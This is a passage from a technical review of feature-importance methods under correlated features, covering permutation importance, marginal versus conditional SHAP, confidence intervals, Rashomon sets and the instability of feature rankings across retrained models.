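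They give two counterexamples to the unconditional reading. In the first, y depends only on x₂, and x₁ is correlated with x₂. x₁ is therefore associated with y, but the best model doesn't use it, so its permutation importance is zero. The second is equivalent to the earlier two-coin example. x₁ on its own is not associated with y, but the best model uses it, so its permutation importance is positive.

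These examples refute the claim that permutation importance measures unconditional association. The positive claim is weaker in practice because it concerns a perfect model. The model x₁ − x₂ falls outside the theorem only because it uses exact duplicates. The forests in the previous section used no exact duplicates, but they still gave importance to an irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.9.

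The experiments by Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more favorable. They used 5,000 cases and ten features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighboring features. With boosted trees, permutation importance, conditional permutation and LOCO all gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. Only the methods that train on one feature alone, or average over subsets as Shapley values do, gave it a positive score. The researchers concede that ordinary permutation has no fully valid statistical test, and that a simple t-test gives too many false positives when correlations are high.

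Ewald and colleagues found the same pattern for the feature "year" in the data on daily bicycle rentals and concluded that year isn't important, which is true only in the conditional sense. Year did help to predict rentals on its own, but their version of the data also contains the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year.

### Testing whether a score could be chance

Even a method with the right target produces scores that vary from sample to sample. The xplainfi package includes several tests. Burk and colleagues distinguish questions about one fitted model from questions about the learning algorithm. A test of one model can use a single set of test data, while a test of the algorithm requires training it repeatedly on different samples.

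Repeated training creates a statistical problem, because the samples overlap. Treating the results as independent would make the uncertainty look too small. The package uses a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, which replaces the usual variance of an average over K repetitions, s²/K, with

s² × (1/K + number of test cases / number of training cases).

With 25 repetitions and a 90–10 split, the correction almost doubles the standard error. The package warns users who apply it with fewer than 10 repetitions.

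For LOCO, an analyst can instead compare the two models' losses case by case on test data to check whether the full model does better more often than chance would explain. The conditional predictive impact test, by David Watson and Marvin Wright, makes a similar comparison after replacing a feature with its knockoff. Burk and colleagues also recommend correcting for the number of features tested. They don't offer intervals for importance scores based on Shapley values, because nobody knows how often such intervals contain the true value.

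### Twelve methods on one cancer data set

Raskutti and colleagues compared twelve methods on 461 breast tumors (362 ductal and 99 lobular) from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They trained a random forest to distinguish the two types from 300 molecular features (150 measurements of messenger RNA, 100 of microRNA and 50 of proteins). The features were strongly dependent. For the median feature, the highest correlation with any other feature was 0.72.

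They converted each method's scores to shares of its total and looked for the main differences between the methods. About 80 percent of the variation came from how widely a method spread importance. Simple correlation and LOCO, for example, spread it over many features, while others concentrated it on a few. Another 14 percent appeared to reflect whether a method emphasizes conditional association or follows the model's response.

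The protein beta-catenin illustrates the second difference. The forest's predictions changed sharply with the protein's level, and the protein scored highly on integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes between a baseline input and the actual one. But knockoffs detected no conditional association between beta-catenin and the tumor type. Conversely, one microRNA had a nearly flat partial dependence plot, though the lasso and knockoffs both rated it highly.

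One method gave all 300 features a score of zero. It scores each feature by the smallest contribution the feature makes to any set of the others, and these data are so redundant that each feature apparently adds nothing to at least one set.

Nobody knows the true answer for these tumors, so the comparison can't show which list is best. The lists disagree partly because the methods used different models as well as different definitions of importance. The researchers computed LOCO with boosted trees and the lasso with a linear model, rather than with the forest.

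### Can better models recover importance more accurately?

Simulations can separate estimation errors from differences in definition, because researchers can calculate the true value of each kind of importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) does this for a new type of model. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained neural network that reads a table of labeled examples and predicts new cases without further training.

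They compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalized linear regression. The 48 scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 cases, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features, and four types of equation. In some pairs both features affected the outcome, and in others only one did and the other was a proxy. They repeated each scenario 50 times.

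The foundation models did best at recovering unconditional importance, which the researchers estimated by training on one feature at a time. On nonlinear equations, TabPFN-3 scored 0.94 and TabICLv2 0.91 for identifying the relevant features, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for the boosted trees.

The advantage was smaller for conditional importance, estimated with LOCO. On nonlinear equations, the estimated and true rankings correlated at about 0.81 to 0.82 for the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the boosted trees. The boosted trees identified the relevant features better in the hardest setting, which had 1,000 cases, 50 features, correlations of 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on products of features. They scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. For importance based on Shapley values, the two types of model were about equally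 accurate.

Part of the advantage may come from the experiment's design. The researchers tuned the boosted trees once, on all the features, and kept the same settings when they retrained on fewer. Trees tuned for 50 features can easily overfit when only one is left. The features were also normally distributed, and the Shapley calculations used their true distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

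## Why do two versions of SHAP disagree about the same prediction?

The importance scores in the previous section describe how a model performs over many cases, but someone denied a loan wants to know about one prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) can explain that prediction. When features are dependent, however, its two main versions can give different explanations of the same model's prediction.

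### Shapley values for one prediction

SHAP treats a prediction as a game in which the features are the players. For any set S of features, v(S) is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the values of the features in S. It equals the average prediction when S is empty and the actual prediction f(x) when S contains every feature. SHAP divides the difference between these two predictions among the features.

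Suppose we reveal a case's features one at a time. Each feature contributes the change in v when we reveal it, and its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. For feature j out of M features, this is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, it is 1/3 if S contains no features or two, and 1/6 for each S that contains one.

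As in regression, this is the only formula that satisfies Shapley's four axioms. Two of them matter in the debate over SHAP. Under Dummy, a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero, and under Linearity, a feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

All four axioms take v as given. But a model trained on ten features can't make a prediction from three, so the analyst must define v by choosing how to fill in the other seven.

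### Two ways to fill in absent features

Let K be the features in S, k their values in the case at hand, and R the remaining features. The two versions of SHAP define v as follows:

marginal SHAP: v(S) = E[f(k, R)]

conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[f(k, R) | K = k]

Here E means the average over the data. Marginal SHAP draws values for the absent features from all cases, whatever the known values are. It usually takes these values together from the same case, so they fit each other but may not fit the known values. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the known values.

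*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and possession of a driving license. Suppose the data include children, and we know only that a person has a license. Marginal SHAP fills in ages from the whole data set, so it runs the model on ten-year-olds with licenses. Conditional SHAP uses only the ages of license holders.

If the features are independent, the two definitions are the same. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes independence and therefore computes the marginal one. It also has to limit the number of sets, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. The algorithm samples some of the sets, estimates v for each by averaging predictions over background cases, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. In the full calculation, each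 set has the weight

(M − 1) / [number of sets of size |S| × |S| × (M − |S|)],

and the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the two versions can disagree. Two features are both 0 in half of all cases and both 1 in the other half. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it does not use x₂. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so SHAP divides the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

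| Known features | v in marginal SHAP | v in conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Marginal SHAP draws x₁ from all cases, so the expected prediction stays at 1/2. Conditional SHAP draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ is 1, and in those cases x₁ is also 1.

In marginal SHAP, revealing x₁ raises v by 1/2 in either order and revealing x₂ never changes it, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. In conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first raises v by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4.

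Conditional SHAP still satisfies the Dummy axiom, which requires a zero attribution only for a feature that never changes v. Here x₂ changes v, although it never changes f.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree at weaker correlations. For a linear model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ and two standard normal features with correlation r, marginal SHAP gives x₁ the value b₁x₁. Rozenfeld derives the conditional value:

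φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

If the model doesn't use x₁, then b₁ = 0 but φ₁ = (r/2)b₂x₁. With r = 0.9, b₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1, the unused feature receives an attribution of 0.45.

### Arguments for the marginal version

Janzing and colleagues regard the marginal formula as the right definition, not as an approximation to the conditional one. They distinguish a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the program. In the world, age may influence income or the two may have a common cause, but inside the program the entered values are simply causes of the output. To find out what an entered value does, we set it and leave the other entries as they would otherwise have been. In the notation for interventions, with Y as the program's output,

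E[Y | do(K = k)] = E[f(k, R)],

which is the marginal formula. The argument requires no causal graph of the world because it makes no claim about the world. In the two-feature example, someone could enter a different x₂ and the output would stay the same, so x₂ should get nothing.

They also tested both versions on linear models, taking coefficient × (value − average) as each feature's correct contribution. Marginal SHAP came closer to these values, but this is weak evidence because that expression is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so treating it as correct assumes the definition in dispute.

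In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) restated the axioms as conditions on the model f instead of the game v. Their version of Dummy requires zero credit for any feature that never changes the model's output, and conditional SHAP violates it. They fitted a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients. The lasso used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP still gave credit to the other seven. If a bank had promised not to use one of those seven, such an explanation could make people think it had broken the promise.

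Conditional SHAP depends heavily on how the analyst estimates it. Suppose the analyst averages the model's predictions over training cases that match the known values exactly, and each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data. Any one measurement then identifies the patient, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit. SHAP averages over every order in which the features could be revealed, so they all get equal credit, whatever the model does. Including near matches reduces the problem, but the results then depend on how close a match must be.

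Their claim that conditional SHAP also violates Linearity is less convincing. Their example explains one function using only y, another using only x, and the sum of the functions using both. If both features are included in all three calculations, the conditional values for the two functions add up to the values for their sum. The example therefore shows that the values depend on which features the analyst includes, not that Linearity fails.

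Sundararajan and Najmi preferred to take the values of absent features from one chosen baseline case, and proved that this is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms about f. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could be a person of the same age, so that the explanation attributes nothing to age and covers only what the applicant could change. The analyst then has to justify the choice of baseline.

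### Arguments for respecting dependence

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) started from the conditional definition. If you know only some of the features, the conditional average is the guess of the model's prediction with the lowest expected squared error. By this standard, Kernel SHAP's independence assumption is an error that can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They kept Kernel SHAP's regression but estimated how the absent features depend on the known ones, for example by treating the features as jointly normal or giving more weight to similar cases. Janzing and colleagues cite this work as an attempt to improve SHAP that makes it worse.

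Whether the marginal version is an error therefore depends on the definition. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) looked for situations where it explains a prediction badly by a more independent standard. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In an ordinary case, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of cases that are outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. A forest trained to detect outliers classified every case correctly.

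A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to the five features that don't fit. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Combining some features from a case near 0 with others from a case near 1 produces a real outlier, and the forest correctly predicts that it is one, so the forest was not extrapolating badly. Marginal SHAP therefore compares the outlier with artificial outliers that its own calculation creates.

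In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for relying on the sex feature. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data, but its average marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations of both networks. It always gives the same explanation of two models that agree on every input that could really occur, because it never evaluates them on any other input.

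Conditional SHAP is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing sex from other features. But it also gives credit to sex when a model relies on a legitimate feature that is correlated with sex. A nonzero value shows that the predictions are associated with sex, but not how the association arises.

Frye and colleagues also connected conditional SHAP to the data. If the model is the best possible, v(S) in conditional SHAP is the best prediction from the features in S alone. They trained a forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD, based on that person's use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional value in the original forest. Marginal values can have no such connection to the data. In a model that predicted the age of abalone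 from strongly dependent weights and lengths, marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative share of the model's accuracy.

### Does the dilemma count against Shapley values?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". If a data set contains x₁, x₂ and their product as a third feature, marginal SHAP almost always evaluates the model on inputs where the third feature is not the product of the other two. Dishonest developers can exploit such inputs. The paper cites work in which a model discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates.

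Conditional SHAP avoids those inputs, but its values change when the analyst adds a redundant feature. Suppose A and B are independent coin tosses, with heads as 1, and the model is f = A × B. When both coins land heads, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/4, so SHAP divides the difference of 3/4 between the features. The analyst then adds a third feature, C, which always equals B.

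| Features in the explanation | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |

The model and its prediction are the same in both rows, but A receives more credit when C is listed, and B and C together receive less than B did alone. If B is a sensitive feature such as race and C is a proxy for it, two auditors could report different figures for the same model because only one of them listed the proxy.

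Some of their objections apply even when features are independent. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. For the input (1, 10), the prediction is 10 and each feature gets 5, although the second feature's value is ten times the first's. They also doubt that people can act on Shapley values. In a model with one standard normal feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², a person with x = 1 already has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. That person might think a higher x would raise the score, but it would lower it.

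Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds to the case against them. It calls a feature irrelevant if the feature occurs in none of the minimal rules that guarantee a prediction, and proves that, for some yes-or-no functions, irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

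*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a compromise that multiplies each prediction by the probability density of its input, so impossible combinations of feature values contribute nothing. One attraction of SHAP was that the shares add up to a difference between predictions, and with this change they no longer do.

### Choosing by purpose

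Chen and colleagues replied that each version is useful for answering a different question. In their first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each rejected loan applicant, they ranked the features by one version of SHAP, changed up to ten of them in that order to their average values, and recorded how the predicted risk fell.

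The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen in a linear model, where a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from setting it to its average. The experiment still illustrates how the conditional version can lead an applicant to work on a feature that has no effect on the bank's decision. However, it only measures the effect of changing the model's inputs, and an applicant cannot change some features, such as age.

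Another experiment used health records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The linear model included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index zero credit. When Chen and colleagues included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit because it was correlated with the other features, and their shares fell. They suggest using this to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but note that checking correlations directly can also detect it.

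The experiment for the biologist's question used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can miss the gene that matters. Marginal SHAP gives the dropped genes no credit, while conditional SHAP spreads credit over the group. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 true genes than the marginal one.

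An elastic net is a linear regression that tends to keep correlated features together. Applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net worked about as well as applying conditional SHAP to the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Both rankings could indicate causes only because the simulated response had no causes outside the measured genes. With a real drug, an unmeasured cause could put the wrong genes at the top of the ranking.

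Chen and colleagues describe marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) object that conditional SHAP describes both the model and the data, because it averages the model's predictions. If the model has not learned a pattern in the data, conditional SHAP will not show it.

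They illustrate the choice with two uses of the model f = x₁. In a court, x₁ is a previous conviction and x₂ is race, and the defendant should learn that race played no part in the calculation. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity, and they think the patient should hear about obesity because losing weight could lower the heart rate. The hospital example assumes that obesity raises the heart rate, which SHAP does not show. Conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit if a third condition caused both.

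To avoid choosing, Michiels and colleagues split each conditional value into two parts. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when we enter the feature's value but keep drawing the absent features as before. The indirect part is the further change when we redraw the absent features to fit that value. In the example with two equal features, the 1/4 for x₁ is entirely direct and the 1/4 for x₂ is entirely indirect. A defendant could see that the model does not use x₂, and an auditor could see that x₂ still carries information about the prediction. The direct part differs from marginal SHAP, which gives x₁ the full 1/2.

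### What current software computes

By 2026 the marginal version had become the usual one in practice. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the most common open-source packages use it, and that Lundberg and his collaborators adopted it in 2020 for its causal interpretation. Gnasso (2026) writes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases of Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for forests and boosted trees, use the marginal version by default. The shapr package computes conditional values, and xplainfi provides importance scores based on either version.

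Tree SHAP also has an older option that estimates absent features from the number of training cases that reached each leaf. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional but note that the trees hold no information about features they never use, so those features get a value of zero. When Frye and colleagues tried Tree SHAP on the drug data, its results roughly followed the marginal values.

Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Whitehouse and colleagues, writing the same year, call the marginal one dominant. Readers of a SHAP plot therefore need to know which version produced it.

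### Confidence intervals

Analysts often measure a feature's overall importance by averaging the absolute values of its SHAP values over many cases. Until 2026 there was no established way to put a confidence interval around this average. Whitehouse and colleagues show that if analysts estimate each SHAP value from a fitted model and then compute the usual interval for an average, errors in the model bias the result. The interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grew, which is generally impossible.

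They add correction terms that cancel the main effect of these errors, so that slower learning is good enough. The absolute value causes a further difficulty because it has a sharp corner at zero, where many cases may lie if a feature is irrelevant to some people. They replace |φ| with the smooth function

|φ| × tanh(β|φ|),

which approaches |φ| as β grows, and increase β with the sample size at a controlled rate.

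The intervals are for marginal SHAP applied to the best possible predictor, not to one fitted model. The theory also assumes that any combination of known and filled-in values could occur, so it doesn't cover a data set that records both gender and pregnancy, or both age and whether someone has a driving license.

Gnasso developed intervals for a global form of conditional SHAP, which divides the variance of a given model's predictions among the features. In one simulation, the model was f = 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Each feature had a variance of 1, so the predictions had a variance of 5.

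| Feature | Conditional importance | Marginal importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.72 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1.28 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |

With 500 cases, the conditional interval for x₂ excluded zero in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal interval did so in 5 percent. Each method therefore detected what it was designed to detect. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

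When the features were independent, the 95 percent intervals were reliable, containing the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time in 100 repetitions. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those features contained the true value only 73 and 68 percent of the time, and larger samples did not solve the problem. The standard error formula understates the uncertainty when features are nearly identical. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one score for the group of features or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

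## Can a ranking of correlated features be stable?

Retraining a model on the same data may change the ranking of the features, even if the new model predicts just as well. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three features, changing only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each describing the data differently.

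### Importance across all good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave Breiman's observation a precise form. They choose a class of models, such as all linear regressions, along with a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class that satisfies

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε.

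To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they divide its loss after shuffling the feature by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. They report the lowest and highest ratios across the Rashomon set, a range they call model class reliance.

Take the earlier equation y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the features and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The true equation has a squared-error loss of 1. Two other linear models are almost as good:

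| Model | Loss | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.05 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1.05 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, each feature's range is 1.5 to 5.1. If the features were uncorrelated, it would be only 2.5 to 3.3.

A good model can rely little on x₁ only if it relies heavily on x₂, but separate ranges for the two features don't show this. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows it by plotting each good model as a point, with its reliance on each feature as the coordinates.

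Finding the whole set is often hard. Rudin reports that researchers can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a data set, and can represent the set for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem. The ranges also depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that importance measures computed over a Rashomon set can be unstable when the data change slightly.

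### Why interchangeable features swap places

Suppose two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. If a model f relies more on x₁, then f′(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁) relies more on x₂ and has the same expected loss. If the training algorithm treats the columns alike, it is equally likely to produce either order. Two independently trained models will then rank the features in opposite orders half the time, ties aside.

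This argument also applies to independent features, since two with equal effects can swap places. Correlation lets good models differ more widely, as in the ranges above, so even features with somewhat unequal effects can swap.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can meet three conditions at once:

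- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher importance score than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

They assume the Rashomon property, which means that one model f scores j higher than k and another model f′ scores k higher than j. The proof is short:

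1. Suppose a ranking meets all three conditions. Because it is complete, it places either j above k or k above j. Say it places j above k.
2. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for f′.
3. But f′ scores k higher, so a faithful ranking must place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had placed k above j in step 1, f would have produced the same contradiction.

The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, so it applies to any type of model and any importance score. The researchers concede that this core result is nearly a restatement of the assumption, since one fixed ranking can't match models that rank the features differently.

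Their summary, "pick two", is not quite right under these definitions. Faithfulness to f requires j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, so a stable ranking can't be faithful to both even if it allows ties. Completeness matters only if we weaken faithfulness to mean that a ranking never reverses a model's order. A tie between j and k then contradicts neither model, so a ranking that allows ties can be both stable and faithful. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to force an order on features like j and k, but we can still rank features that all good models order the same way.

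Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues had already proposed such a ranking in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021). Their ranking places one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees, and leaves other pairs unordered. Two features may therefore be unordered relative to each other even though both rank above a third.

### How unevenly do boosted trees divide the credit?

The theorem doesn't show how much more credit one correlated feature gets than another. To estimate this for boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues make further assumptions about training. They suppose that the feature chosen for the first split absorbs the signal it shares with its partner. Later trees can then use only the part of the partner that the first feature doesn't predict, which is 1 − ρ² of its variance at a correlation of ρ. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits.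 The first feature is then over-weighted by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so out of 100 splits the first feature would get 84 and its partner 16. In their own simulations, the imbalance was much smaller:

| Tree depth | Ratio of splits, correlation 0.3 | Ratio of splits, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
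| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |

They therefore corrected the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of the signal that each tree captures. A single split on a normally distributed feature captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64 percent. The best-fitting α for trees with one split was 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.9 at a correlation of 0.9. The corrected formula does not fit trees of depth 10, which favor one feature even when the correlation is low. The researchers advise treating all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

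The ratio depends on the algorithm. With a lasso, it is infinite if the model drops one of the two features. In a random forest, it should approach 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree trains independently. The order can still flip, since even a tiny difference in importance decides which feature ranks first.

### How common are unstable rankings?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets, training 20 XGBoost models on each with different random seeds. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in the less common order in more than 10 percent of the models. By this definition, 52 data sets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

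Their introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68 percent of data sets, but the survey counted any correlated pair that changed order, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. They also call 68 percent a lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair that flips 10 percent of the time. But a pair that really flips only 5 percent of the time has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted as unstable, and a data set with hundreds of pairs has many chances for this error.

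High correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable. In a data set on breast tumors, two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 percent of comparisons, but another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance, did so in only 2 percent. In a data set of 32,581 LendingClub loans, three pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.5, and none was unstable.

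Some of the measured instability came from the experiments' design. On the tumor data, 37 percent of all pairs were unstable when each model had its own test set, but 23 percent were when all the models shared one. XGBoost also produces the same model from every seed if it uses all the rows and columns for each tree, so the ranking then changes only when the data or settings change.

### Averaging over retrained models

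Breiman suggested combining many competing models as "one possible fix" for their multiplicity. Caraker and colleagues apply this idea to explanations. Their method, called DASH, works as follows:

1. Train about 25 models independently, with different random seeds.
2. Compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, then average over the models.
3. For each pair of features, divide the difference between their averages by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

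The model in use stays the same, and only the explanation changes. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 percent, though elsewhere the paper gives a figure below 1 percent. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), reports that the stability of rankings (1 is perfect) rose from 0.339 to 0.925 on the tumor data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices. A single large model with the same total number of trees gave the least reproducible rankings, so the benefit comes from training the models independently.

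Twenty-five models are not always enough. For the two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate was still 30 percent with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably used the same ones. According to their formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

Averages are almost never exactly equal, so a ranking based on them also needs a rule for when to count two features as tied. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on an outcome that depended on x₁ and x₂ in the same way. For a case where the two features had equal values, the SHAP values from the averaged network were 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁. x₁ ranked first in one of the five networks, which had the second-lowest test error.

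Passing the test for a difference doesn't make the order reliable in a single model. If the test statistic from 25 models is exactly 1.96, the average gap between the features is only 0.39 times the standard deviation of the gap across models. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 35 percent of individual models would put the features in the opposite order.

### Features that are only nearly interchangeable

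For the theorem, a single dissenting model is enough, but in practice it matters how often models dissent. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' importance scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. If the gaps are roughly normal, the share of models with the less common order is

Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 50 percent when Δ is zero, 31 percent when Δ is half of σ, and 2 percent when Δ is twice σ. Caraker and colleagues compared this with 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets. It matched well when Δ/σ was above 0.5, but below that it predicted 40 percent on average when the actual share was 18 percent.

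It is less clear how much the features' effects must differ for the ranking to be stable. At a correlation of 0.7, the ranking stopped flipping once the true coefficients differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, one of the paper's tables shows a flip rate of 48 percent for that same difference, while another shows zero.

### Does conditional SHAP escape?

Caraker and colleagues argue that switching to conditional SHAP does not make the ranking stable when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Their experiments do not test this claim, because they used the shap package's "interventional" mode, which computes marginal SHAP. Their proof also requires at least one model that gives the two features unequal conditional scores.

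If two features are always equal, no such model exists. As in the earlier example, conditional SHAP gives both the same value, so they tie without any averaging. When the correlation is less than perfect, the order can still flip, but the gap between the two features is smaller than with marginal SHAP. For the model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ at a correlation of 0.9, the average absolute SHAP value of x₁ is three times that of x₂ with marginal SHAP, but only about 1.2 times with conditional SHAP.

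### A theorem about a single model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents another well-known impossibility result, which doesn't involve retraining or correlation. It concerns what one can infer from a feature's score about how a single fixed model behaves near one case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's credit score.

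The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" here means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, not that a ranking has no ties. "Linear" means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that no method can have both properties, but SHAP does.

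Suppose, for example, that a feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and compare the models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. At x = 0 both predict 0, which is also their average prediction, so SHAP gives the feature a score of 0 in both. Yet raising the feature raises the first model's prediction and lowers the second's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score if the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. They construct a model with the desired behavior near the case, then adjust its predictions far away until the average produces the desired score. No rule based on the score alone can therefore guarantee better results than guessing for every model in the class:

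specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If the rule is meant to detect models that respond to a feature, its sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting a model that responds, and its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly classifying a model that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the models people train. The researchers tested this on neural networks for standard data sets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature. For tables of data, a model's slope or LIME could do better. The researchers recommend changing the input and running the model again, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

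*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes to solve this by scoring groups instead of individual features.

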